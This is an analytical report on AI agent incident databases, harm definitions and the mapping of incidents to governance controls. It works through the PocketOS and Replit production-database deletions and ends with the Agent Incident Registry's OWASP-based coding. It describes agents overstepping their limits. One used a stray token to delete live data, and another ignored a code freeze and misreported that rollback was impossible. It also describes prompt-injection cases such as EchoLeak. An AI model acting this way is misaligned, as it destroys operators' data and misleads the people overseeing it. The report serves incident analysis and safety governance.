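# Tracking AI agent incidents and mapping them to governance controls

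## Agent incidents, governance controls and systemic risk

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system leads to harm. Researchers, volunteers and intergovernmental bodies have kept public lists of these incidents for some years so that others can avoid repeating them, as aviation authorities and computer-security teams do in their fields. More recently, some have begun to record incidents involving AI agents, which act on computers and accounts instead of only answering questions, and to link each incident to the safeguard that was missing or failed. They hope the links will show organisations which safeguards to put in first, and that the lists will help people notice if failures become more frequent as more agents go into use, or start to spread from one system to many.

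### From answers to actions

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser, a terminal (a text window for typing commands to a computer) or somebody's email account. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), one of the newer specialised lists, covers systems that "call tools, browse, write code, drive, or act with delegated authority".

A person who reads a chatbot's wrong answer may catch the mistake before acting on it, but an agent has already sent the message or deleted the file by the time anyone looks. How much damage an agent can do depends less on what its underlying model knows than on what its account can access. An error at one step also carries into the next. Agents read web pages and messages written by strangers, some of which contain planted instructions that an agent may carry out with its owner's permissions. An out-of-scope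 effect is a change an agent makes to something its operator had not authorised it to touch.

A recent entry in the AI Incident Database covers evaluations that Trajectory Labs, a firm that tests AI models for safety, ran in late October 2026. In these evaluations, agents interacted with the staff and website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch had not approved the first of the three events or been told about it. The database's editors classified the case as attempted website exploits and impersonation of staff. Whether an attempted break-in belongs on a list of harms depends on how the list defines harm.

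### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich economies, hopes many jurisdictions will share its definition of an AI incident. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which "the development, use or malfunction" of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four kinds of harm: injury or damage to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard has the same definition, except that the event "could plausibly lead to" such harm.

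A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards, while the editors of the AI Incident Database count them as incidents. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that the database's Incident 8 concerns Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that AIAAIC, a third repository, also includes events that only potentially cause harm. They find the same split across the field; legal definitions are mostly narrower still.

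"Hazard" also covers much more than near misses. In November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed Google's plan to launch satellites carrying AI chips as a hazard, although nothing had nearly gone wrong. It therefore helps to check how much of any total is realised harm, meaning harm that a real party suffered, rather than harm that somebody foresaw or showed to be possible in a test.

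### The four general repositories

The AI Incident Database is a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit organisation. Anyone may submit a report, usually a news story, and editors group all reports about one event under a single incident number. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, the Collaborative's director, McGregor (2026), put the total number of reports in May 2026 at 6,173. In mid-November the highest incident number on the home page was 1828.

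Those numbers increase unevenly. Atherton (2026), one of the editors, announced 148 new incident numbers for May to July 2026 and cautioned that some concerned older events and that the editors' research projects produce clusters, such as a collection of reporting from Kosovo in this batch. The next 210 numbers took about three and a half months. The apparent rise from 49 to 60 incidents a month therefore partly reflects the editors' work schedule.

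The OECD's Monitor is almost fully automated, and the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps. A news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into "events". A small language model discards AI-related events that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incident, hazard or unrelated. The models then label each article separately, and the majority label among an event's articles becomes the event's label. Another model writes the summary and judges whether the event is already on the list. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate entry. The OECD showed about 17,048 entries in mid-September 2026 and about 19,288 on 22 November, or some 33 new ones a day.

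AIAAIC stands for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies. Charlie Pownall founded it in 2019, according to beSpacific, and its curators add cases by hand from public sources. Its current size is available only as part of a combined count. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged three repositories as they stood in early September 2026 and counted 9,001 distinct incidents since 2016. AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database together supplied 2,872 of these, and the OECD's Monitor added another 6,129. The Monitor listed about 17,000 entries before the researchers removed hazards and duplicates. They also found that the companies that provide or deploy the systems report fewer than 2% of incidents.

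For the MIT AI Incident Tracker, researchers at MIT use a language model to classify records from the AI Incident Database by cause, type of risk and severity. In March 2026 the tracker covered 1,366 incidents drawn from 5,499 reports, according to Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Because the tracker collects no incidents of its own, finding the same pattern in both it and the database is not independent confirmation. The tracker's labels are also less reliable than they look. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently rated ten incidents, and their agreement on severity scored 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best models matched this low baseline.

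### Why a count is not a rate

None of these totals shows how dangerous AI systems are to use. A raw count, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out, mixes at least three things: how much people use the systems, which they call exposure; how often a given amount of use ends in harm; and how likely anyone is to observe the harm and report it. In simplified form:

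recorded incidents = exposure × harms per unit of exposure × share of harms recorded

Agents' exposure might be measured in runs, hours or actions. Suppose that in one year agents make a million runs, one run in 10,000 does harm, and journalists report a tenth of the cases. That makes 100 harms and 10 records. The next year agents make five million runs, one in 20,000 does harm, and journalists, now more interested, report a fifth of the cases. That makes 250 harms and 50 records. The number of records has grown fivefold and the number of harms two and a half times, while the rate of harm per run has halved. Someone who had only the list of incidents would see only the growth in records.

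The number of records can also be a poor guide to the number of harms. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a US user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. They estimated that these entries represented two conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. The 2025 estimate is much higher because three of that year's entries were composite accounts covering many users. They propose estimating harm and exposure separately for two periods and comparing the trends. They call the trajectory "mitigating" if exposure rises and harm per unit of exposure falls, and "escalating" if both rise. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of a hundred, they give no answer. They concede that for most AI harms nobody publishes figures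 on use.

The OECD measures reported incidents as a proportion of all AI news events. In a January presentation, the OECD (2026) said that the number of reported incidents was rising while this proportion held steady, and the Monitor's page now shows the proportion falling. But the proportion also depends on the volume of other AI news, so a month full of stories about AI companies' share prices would lower it without making any agent safer.

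Selection bias, the distortion that arises when recorded incidents do not represent all incidents, is another problem. Mengesha and colleagues note that news-based lists favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow and diffuse ones. Older fields have the same difficulty. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) points out that NASA, which collects voluntary reports from aviation staff, says they cannot be used to establish a total frequency or a stable trend.

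### Controls and crosswalks

A governance control is a technical, organisational or legal safeguard meant to prevent, detect or limit harm. Examples include narrow permissions for an agent, human approval before a payment, and a legal duty to report accidents. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) extracted 831 measures from 13 frameworks that governments, standards bodies and research groups published between 2023 and 2025. They sorted the measures into the four groups and 23 subcategories of the MIT AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy.

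| Group | Measures | Largest subcategory | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | 248 | Risk management (125) | Anonymous channels through which staff can raise concerns |
| Technical and security | 101 | Model safety engineering (38) | Protecting a model's files against theft |
| Operational process | 295 | Testing and auditing (127) | Releasing a system in stages |
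| Transparency and accountability | 171 | Risk disclosure (44) | Sharing reports of incidents and near misses |

Sixteen measures, including "avoiding hype", did not fit any category. The figures show how often the 13 documents propose each kind of measure. Saeri and colleagues did not assess how well the measures work, what they cost or how they interact. The list also fits agents only loosely. Its "access management" subcategory covers who may use an AI system and for what purpose, but none of the 23 headings is specifically about what the system itself may access. This is probably because most of the documents focus more on the developers of the most capable models than on the firms that buy them.

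Seven of the 13 frameworks explicitly tie their measures to risks. One of them, the Unified Control Framework, pairs a control for validating a system's alignment with the risk that an AI pursues goals in conflict with human ones. A crosswalk of incidents starts from events that have happened rather than risks that people fear. It is a table that links each incident record to one or more entries in a list of risks or controls. Here is an invented example.

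| Invented incident | Narrow permissions | Human approval | Live monitoring | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A purchasing agent, asked for a quote, orders 400 chairs | absent | absent | absent | present |
| An email agent obeys an instruction hidden in a message and forwards a contract to a stranger | present | absent | present | unknown |
| A clean-up agent starts deleting backups; a technician sees an alert and stops it in time | absent | present, but the approver did not read the request | present | absent |

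If the records are complete, narrow permissions were absent in two of the three cases in the table, and human approval was also absent in two. Absence is the easiest thing to code, but it is weak evidence that the control would have prevented the incident. For example, live monitoring was absent when the agent ordered the chairs, but the order took a second to place, so an alert would have come afterwards.

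To decide which control would have prevented an event, a coder has to imagine the event with that control in place. The email agent had to read and send mail to do its job, so narrow permissions would not have stopped the incident. Human approval might have stopped it if the human had looked at the attachment, but the backup case shows that people approve things unread, so two careful coders could disagree. A duty to report is never coded as preventing the event, because the report comes afterward, though it might prevent the next one at another firm.

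The table cannot show which control reduces risk overall, because it contains only failures. Suppose that 1,000 firms use such agents and that 900 of them have not narrowed the agents' permissions. Two incidents among those 900 firms would be a rate of 0.2%, and one incident among the other 100 would be a rate of 1%. The firms with the control would have had incidents more than four times as often, perhaps because they trust their agents with riskier work, yet the table would show the control missing in most cases. Three incidents prove nothing either way, but even three hundred would leave the same problem unless the number of firms with the control and no incident were also known.

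### Two meanings of systemic risk

Each row of that table concerns one operator. Systemic risk, in the general sense, is the risk that failures spread or occur together and so damage a whole sector or society. Failures can spread when one compromised agent passes instructions to others, and they can occur together when many systems share a model, a supplier or a weakness, which engineers call common-cause failure. In September 2026 Rohit Jain, a deputy governor of the Reserve Bank of India, warned of this second kind of risk in finance, where many institutions may come to depend on a few technology providers. The OECD's Monitor lists the warning as a hazard.

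The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses the term more narrowly, for risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Such a risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and be able to spread at scale along the value chain. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. An event can be systemic in the general sense but not the legal one, or the reverse. If thousands of small firms ran agents on a modest model and a flaw in it made all the agents fail at once, that would be a systemic failure in the general sense but probably not under the Act. A single frontier model that helped someone make a biological weapon could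 fall within the Act even if no other system failed.

Incident lists have trouble capturing systemic risk in the general sense. Definitions can allow for it. Perset and Aranda accept that small incidents may accumulate into a serious one, and they define an "AI disaster" as a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. In practice, however, editors work event by event. Paeth and colleagues write that harm spread thinly over thousands of people may be invisible in any single event, and that although the AI Incident Database indexes such cases, they are perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare. Common-cause failure is a more practical problem, because a thousand small outages can be recognised as one event only if somebody has recorded which model each agent ran on and what it had permission to do. The AI Incident Database has a field for the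 system involved, but *The Agent Incident Registry* rates its coverage of how agents fail as partial and finds no explicit fields for this information in the other three repositories.

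## A deleted production database: tracing one incident to the missing controls

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, which held live customer data. PocketOS is a small firm that sells booking and payment software to car-rental businesses. Its founder and the company that hosted the database both published accounts, so the case is a good worked example of mapping an incident to controls. The accounts disagree in places, and some of those disagreements determine which control to classify as missing.

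### What happened and when

The agent was Cursor, Anysphere's coding tool, running on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026), PocketOS founder Jer Crane wrote that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Instead of asking, it decided to delete a volume, a block of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. To do so, it used a token, which works like a password, that it found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains. The agent sent a single request with it to Railway's API, the interface through which programs send Railway commands. Nine seconds later the production volume was gone, and so, as far as Crane could see, were its backups.

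The next morning, customers arrived at car-rental offices that had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Crane wrote on Saturday 25 April that the deletion happened "yesterday afternoon", which makes it Friday 24 April. He also places it one day after a Railway announcement of 23 April, which gives the same date, as does *Incident 1469* in the AI Incident Database. However, the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) carries the date Monday 27 April, and Leib's ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), treats Saturday as the day of the incident. Anyone who merges incident lists by matching dates could count this event more than once.

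The harm was also smaller than some records suggest. By Sunday, Crane had announced that the data was back. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored it within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. The OECD lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, but 30 hours is the time between the deletion and Crane's post, and his customers were already working again from the old copy when he wrote it. PocketOS and its customers still suffered realised harm through a chaotic Saturday and a great deal of manual work.

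### Writing the chain and testing each link

The mapping takes four steps. The first is to write down the events as a chain in which each link made the next possible. The second is to look for a control that could have broken each link, and the third is to name whoever could have put that control in place. The fourth is to ask whether PocketOS would still have lost its data that Friday if that one control had worked and nothing else had been different.

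| Link in the chain | Control that could have broken it | Who owned it | Would PocketOS still have lost its data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent responds to a credential mismatch by trying to delete a volume | A person approves every destructive command | Cursor supplies the setting; PocketOS turns it on | No, if the person read the request |
| The agent finds a token in an unrelated file | Tokens kept where the agent cannot read them | PocketOS | No, unless another token lay within reach |
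| A token made for web domains also permits deletion | Tokens limited to one kind of operation | Railway | No |
| Railway's API deletes the volume on the first request | Confirmation through a channel the agent cannot use | Railway | No, if the person noticed what the message asked |
| The same link | A delay during which the customer can undo the deletion | Railway | Only until somebody pressed undo |
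| The backups disappear along with the volume | Backups elsewhere that the customer can find and restore | Railway and PocketOS | Yes, but perhaps only for an hour |

The two companies describe Railway's tokens differently. Crane complains that the tokens have no limits and that each is "effectively root", meaning that its holder can do anything. Railway's account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (2026), lists four kinds of access. A token can cover a whole account, one workspace, or a single environment within a project, such as staging. The fourth kind is a login through which a user grants an outside app particular permissions. Crane's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens steered people towards too much access.

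The what-if test suggests that "control present, customer did not use it" would be the wrong code for this incident. The narrower tokens limit where their holder can act, but Crane needed one that limited which actions its holder could take. If he was managing the domains of his live service, as seems likely, even a narrow token would have needed access to production, and it could probably have deleted the production volume too. Crane exaggerated when he wrote that every token was unlimited, but he was probably right that none of the ordinary ones would have fitted the job.

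Railway had also just begun promoting a connection designed for agents, which uses short-lived tokens that are never stored in a file. Even if PocketOS had used it, the agent would still have found the old token, so a safer connection helps only if the old, unsafe access is also removed.

A prompt asking the user to type the volume's name would have stopped a careless person, but an agent can type a name. Crane therefore asks for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as one by text message or email. The drawback is that companies also run unattended scripts that create and delete volumes many times a day, and Abdelwahab points out that these scripts rely on the API acting immediately.

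Railway chose the delay instead. Its web dashboard already held deleted volumes for 48 hours before the incident. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that the API now does the same. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, so a 48-hour delay would have been enough for him, but it would not help a firm that took three days to notice.

Railway's staff knew that deletion worked differently through the dashboard and the API. In a Railway forum thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a customer asked for help with a volume that disappeared on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. An employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48 hours applied only to the dashboard. Railway's documentation gave the same warning. This evidence is useful for the mapping because it shows that the control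 was absent by design and that Railway, as its owner, could have acted sooner.

The backups are the hardest row to code. Crane quotes Railway's documentation, which says that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and concludes that he never had real backups. Abdelwahab answers that Railway always keeps "disaster backups" at another site, and that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable on screen. Since the data came back, separate copies of some kind must have existed. But Crane did not know about them, and more than a day after the deletion Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything. Coding separate backups as "absent" would therefore be wrong, but "present" would be misleading because PocketOS had no published way to get them back, which Crane also demands. PocketOS could also have kept its own recent copy with a different company.

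Human approval is best coded as "unknown". Crane quotes Cursor's claims that its guardrails can stop commands that would destroy production systems, but does not say whether he had turned on command approval. A legal commentary on Mondaq asserts, without giving a source, that the configuration did not enforce approval. Even if approval was on, it might not have worked. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor team member acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep the agent from changing anything until the user agrees.

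The table leaves out the written rules in the agent's instructions, though Crane counts them among the safeguards that failed. The rule the agent later quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code. Deleting a volume at a hosting company is not a git command, so the rule's intent covered this case but its wording did not. An instruction also cannot block a request, and Crane writes that system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, are "advisory, not enforcing".

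So at least four controls, owned by three companies, pass the test, because any one of them would probably have spared PocketOS the weekend's disruption if it had worked properly. Counting the incident as evidence for only one of them would be arbitrary.

### Which records would test each cause

The chain above describes what happened but does not explain why the agent chose to delete anything. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a framework for that question, adapted from methods for investigating human error in fields such as aviation. It divides possible causes into three groups. System factors stay the same wherever the agent works. They are its training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt, and the scaffolding, which is the code around the model that assembles its inputs and passes its commands to tools. Contextual factors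 are specific to the situation and consist of the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or action that show in the agent's behaviour. System and contextual factors produce cognitive errors, which lead directly to the incident. The paper stresses that "cognitive error" is a way of classifying behaviour and does not imply that an agent has a human-like mind.

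They then match each group of causes to the records that could confirm it. Applied to PocketOS, their scheme looks roughly like this.

| Suspected cause | Group | Records that would test it | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules covered git commands but not API requests | System | System prompt and project rules as they stood on 24 April | Cursor, PocketOS |
| Cursor's guardrail was off, or missed the request | System | Settings, scaffolding logs, log of recent software changes | Cursor, PocketOS |
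| Training made the model more likely to finish a task than to stop and ask | System | Training documentation; repeated runs of the same model version in a copy of the situation | Anthropic |
| An over-powerful token lay within reach | Contextual | The file, the token's permissions, Railway's request log | PocketOS, Railway |
| Staging and production were easy to confuse | Contextual | Layout of the volumes and environments; Railway's documentation on that date | Railway |
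| The agent took the volume to be staging only | Cognitive (understanding) | The model's reasoning text and the commands before the deletion | Cursor, perhaps Anthropic |
| The agent did not weigh safer options, such as asking | Cognitive (decision-making) | The same reasoning text | Cursor, perhaps Anthropic |

No single company holds all of this evidence, and much of it may expire. Ezell and colleagues note that, as of 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and that some business customers could arrange for it to keep none. If similar terms covered PocketOS, the most useful evidence about the agent's choices may have been deleted by the end of May, unless somebody asked to preserve it.

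The two causes at the bottom of the table come from the agent's so-called confession. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database, it listed the rules it had broken. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and should have asked first. Crane treats this as the agent speaking "on the record". José Goudet Alvim (2026), in *Bad Vibes*, objects that an agent can no more confess than a beetle walking on a keyboard can. Futurism warned that Crane's account is not wholly reliable because it depends on the agent's own diagnosis.

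Goudet Alvim's comparison goes too far, since the reply contains specific statements that someone could check against the logs. But a language model asked an accusing question is likely to produce a plausible apology whether or not it describes what led to the action. Text the model wrote before it acted would be better evidence, though Ezell and colleagues concede that models' written reasoning does not always reflect how they reached an answer.

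Ezell and colleagues ran into the same limit in their worked example, a flaw called EchoLeak in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could confidently name the planted email as a contextual cause from public information. But they could say only that Copilot's cognitive error may have been mistaking the hidden commands for the user's, or recognising them as malicious and obeying anyway.

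The public evidence on PocketOS is lopsided in the same way. Crane and Railway both confirm that the token had broad permissions and that the deletion was immediate, but there is almost no independent evidence about the model or Cursor's software. An analyst who codes only what the evidence supports will tend to blame the systems around the agent, partly because they are better documented.

### The agent or the missing safeguards

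Commentators quickly disagreed about whom to blame. Cooper described the event to ABC News as the work of a "rogue customer AI", though in the same sentence he mentioned the unlimited token and the old API route that lacked a delay. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and put off the question of the model's responsibility. Goudet Alvim wrote that Crane should be ashamed of shifting the blame for his own decisions. Some Railway customers agreed with Goudet Alvim. In a forum thread begun by sungkhum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one replied that people would be fine as long as they did not leave a key in a random file. Others in the thread wanted narrower tokens.

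The Mondaq commentary argues that the lesson is about governance, and that any overprivileged contractor could have taken the same shortcut. Its list of failures is close to the table above, but a coder who relied on it would copy its mistakes into a crosswalk. For example, it calls the deletion request unauthenticated, when the problem was that the request carried a valid token.

What-if reasoning cannot settle this dispute by itself. PocketOS would have kept its data if the agent had stopped and asked, or if the token had permitted only changes to domains, so both the agent's behaviour and the missing safeguard were necessary for this harm. People who blame the safeguards have a good practical argument that a token without permission to delete can never delete anything, whereas better training only makes a model choose badly less often. People who blame the agent can reply that narrowing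 one token closes only one route, and that an agent that responds to an obstacle by searching unrelated files for passwords will do so elsewhere, including where nobody has noticed a gap yet.

One could test this disagreement by putting the same model in many environments, each with a different weak point, and measuring how often it goes looking for one. If it rarely does, PocketOS was mostly unlucky in its setup, but if it often does, the incident reflects a general tendency of the model.

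Until somebody runs that test, the control entered in the crosswalk will depend on where the coder assumes the fault lies. If the coder blames the agent, the controls are ones that Anthropic and Cursor own, such as changes in training, tests before release and filters on commands. If the coder blames Railway, the controls are limits on tokens and delayed deletion. If the coder blames PocketOS, they are better password handling and an independent backup.

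In the AI Incident Database, software using MIT's scheme classified Incident 1469 as "lack of capability or robustness", with AI as the main cause. The database's editors name Cursor, Anysphere and Anthropic as the alleged developers and PocketOS and Crane as the deployers. They list Railway's API among the systems involved but do not name Railway itself as a responsible party. Someone choosing a control from these labels alone would probably choose a better model, but PocketOS was already using the best one Anthropic sold at the time.

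### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Nine months earlier, an agent from Replit, whose service lets people build software by describing it, deleted a production database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. SaaStr reports that the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Its founder, Jason Lemkin, had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything, and had repeated the instruction in eleven all-caps warnings.

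Ezell and colleagues' framework includes an unclear task among its contextual factors, but that does not explain this case because the instruction was very clear. SaaStr says the decisive weakness was that a single database served both development and live use. Replit had given the agent direct access to the live data, so it did not need a stray token.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier state. Fortune (2025) reported that this was false and that Lemkin recovered the data by hand. This is a good reason not to rely on an agent's account of its own failure. Although Lemkin recovered the data, the automated entry in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) gives "permanent data loss" as a reason for counting the event as an incident.

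Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a postmortem, according to NDTV, and announced separate databases for development and production, better rollback and a planning mode in which the agent cannot change anything. SaaStr ran its own what-if test of these measures and concluded that separate databases would have prevented the deletion entirely, but that the planning mode would not truly have enforced a freeze. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent reads live data through a read-only copy, so the protection no longer depends on the agent obeying an instruction.

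Neither fix would have prevented the other incident. PocketOS already had a separate staging environment, but its agent used a token to get out of it. Limiting tokens would not have helped SaaStr, whose agent already had access. The database's software gave Incident 1152, the Replit case, and the PocketOS deletion identical labels, including "lack of capability or robustness" and AI as the main cause. Counting those labels would make the two incidents look like one recurring problem, although they need different fixes.

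In both cases the victim had wrong information about recovery, which neither label covers. Lemkin got it from the agent, and Crane got it from Railway's screen and documentation. Better information would not have prevented either deletion, but it would have shortened both emergencies.

### What one case can establish

A single well-documented case can show that a control was absent, and the what-if test can make it plausible that the control would have helped. A single case can also disprove a general claim. Crane had bought the most expensive model available and written safety rules for it, and he told ABC News that he "thought we were protected". The deletion shows that these two measures do not guarantee safety.

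Tracing one incident cannot show how often a missing control leads to harm because, like the invented table of three incidents, it leaves out everyone who had the same gap and no accident. We would need to know how many Railway customers left unlimited tokens on computers where agents worked, for how many hours, and how many of them lost a volume. Selection bias also affects which losses get attention. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, while the customer who lost a volume on 13 April got a single reply on a forum.

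Railway can now collect some of the missing figures more easily. It could record a near miss each time a customer reverses an API deletion within the 48 hours, noting the type of token used and, where it can tell, whether an agent sent the request. Dividing the near misses for each type of token by the number of those tokens in use would start to give a rate.

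## The Agent Incident Registry: 487 records linked to a list of security risks

Different incident lists give different dates for the PocketOS deletion and different accounts of the damage. Enkrypt AI, a company that sells security software for AI agents, is trying to give every such event one permanent number, at least one checked source and one set of labels. When the curators of its Agent Incident Registry froze a copy for analysis on 5 September 2026, it held 487 records of events disclosed since 2022. They link most of these records to an established list of security risks.

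### How an event becomes a record

Enkrypt AI's *About AIR* (2026) calls the registry "CVE for agent incidents". CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a numbering system that lets companies, researchers and security tools refer to a software flaw by the same name. The Replit deletion is AIR-2025-0061 in the registry, and no other event will receive that number.

The curators gathered leads from 17 sources, including incident databases, lists of software flaws, researchers' write-ups, press reports and court filings. They worked through these sources instead of searching for particular kinds of attack, so that they could apply their categories consistently. This produced 602 candidates, which they reduced to 487 records by merging 115 duplicates.

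A candidate becomes a record only after a curator retrieves a source and copies a sentence that confirms the event. Outsiders can submit cases under the same rule, and Enkrypt AI's *Submit an incident* (2026) says that leads that fail it are quarantined and left out of the total. This is stricter than the OECD Monitor's automated sorting of news articles. But a quotation proves only that a source made a claim. For example, a record that accurately quoted Jer Crane on the loss of PocketOS's backups would still be wrong about the backups. Thirty records also rely on second-hand reporting.

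One curator made or settled the first labels. A second person then reviewed all 487 records but could see those labels. This helps catch slips and omissions, but it cannot measure how often two people working separately would choose the same label. That matters because MIT's two experts agreed only weakly when they rated severity independently.

The labels record who acted (for instance, the agent itself or a person relying on its output), how the event became public, and whether a real party was harmed. They also cover the kind of system involved, what triggered the event, how independently the agent acted, and which safeguards are mentioned in the source. If none are mentioned, the curators enter "unknown" rather than "absent". Each event counts once, so a malware campaign with thousands of victims has the same weight as one deleted folder.

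### From an incident to a risk, and from a risk to a control

The crosswalk links the records to the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications. OWASP is a non-profit community known for its lists of the most serious security risks in software. According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed to the agent list, and its reviewers included people from the US standards agency NIST and the European Commission. The examples in this table come from the launch announcement by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*.

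| Code | OWASP's name | In plain words | Example at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | Someone plants instructions that change what the agent is trying to do | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a tool it may use, but in an unsafe way | Amazon Q, an assistant for programmers |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | The agent, or an attacker working through it, abuses a password or permission | None |
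| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A plug-in, model or update from outside is hostile or corrupted | An exploit of GitHub's connector for agents |
| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | Commands run somewhere that no code should run | A flaw in AutoGPT, an early agent |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | Corrupted material in the agent's stored information affects its later decisions | An attack on Gemini's memory |
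| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges, alters or intercepts messages between agents | None |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | One fault spreads to other agents, sessions or workflows | None |
| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | A person trusts a wrong or deceptive output and takes the harmful step | None |
| ASI10 | Rogue agents | The agent acts harmfully or deceptively outside its authorised role | The Replit deletion |

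Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe the ten entries as "not theoretical risks" but name an incident for only six of them. The other four include cascading failures and forged messages between agents, the two closest to systemic risk.

The registry's curators found 451 of their 487 records within the list's scope. The other 36 are mostly failures of perception or planning in machines that do not run on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. The 451 records have 964 codes in total, about 2.1 each, and 350 records have more than one. For 271 records, at least one code comes from a curator's earlier judgement. For 175, or 39%, software rules assigned every code, mostly from the record's other labels. For the remaining five, a curator overrode the rules.

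Every record in scope has a code, but that is not evidence that the list fits well, because entries as broad as "rogue agents" cover almost anything. The rules also make some patterns circular. If a rule assigns the goal hijack code to records labeled "planted instructions", the two will always appear together, and we learn nothing new about agents from the overlap.

The PocketOS incident shows that assigning codes still takes a lot of judgement. Under the curators' written criteria, the deletion would probably count as identity abuse, because the agent used a token meant for web domains, and as a rogue agent, because nobody had authorised it to delete anything. Whether it was also tool misuse is harder to decide. That code requires the agent to stay within the privileges it had received, and the token permitted deletion, although Crane had never intended it to.

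These codes refer to OWASP's ten risks, so finding a safeguard requires another table that links risks to controls. OWASP published one in May 2026, described on the page for OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026). It maps the ten risks to the requirements of AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and the requirements back to the risks. It also lists eight areas where AIUC-1 may need new or broader requirements, including agents' identities and ways of containing agents while they run.

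A second route is LatticeFlow AI's *OWASP / Agentic Top 10*, a framework from a firm that assesses AI systems. It maps the ten risks to 41 controls. The four under identity abuse are short-lived credentials limited to one task, separate sessions, repeated permission checks, and alerts when an agent gains permissions indirectly. Short-lived credentials might have saved PocketOS's data if nobody had left the old token accessible. Human approval of destructive operations comes under tool misuse. The delayed deletion that Railway adopted is under neither heading, so someone going from incident to risk to control would miss it.

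Counting makes this worse, because LatticeFlow AI lists some form of human confirmation under at least five of the ten risks. Anyone who used this framework to convert the registry's 964 codes into controls would find human approval near the top almost regardless of what happened in the incidents. Matching two lists of categories cannot show whether a particular control would have stopped a particular event, which is the purpose of the what-if test from the PocketOS case.

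### Realised harm and the route to publicity

Enkrypt AI separates realised harm from researchers' demonstrations, even those on a live system. It also records how each event became public. "In the wild" means that somebody observed a real attack, misuse or campaign, and "safety failure" means that no attacker triggered the event. In a responsible disclosure, someone reports a weakness so that the supplier can fix it. A research demonstration shows that an agent can be made to fail.

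| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Safety failure | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All records | 487 | 184 | 38% |

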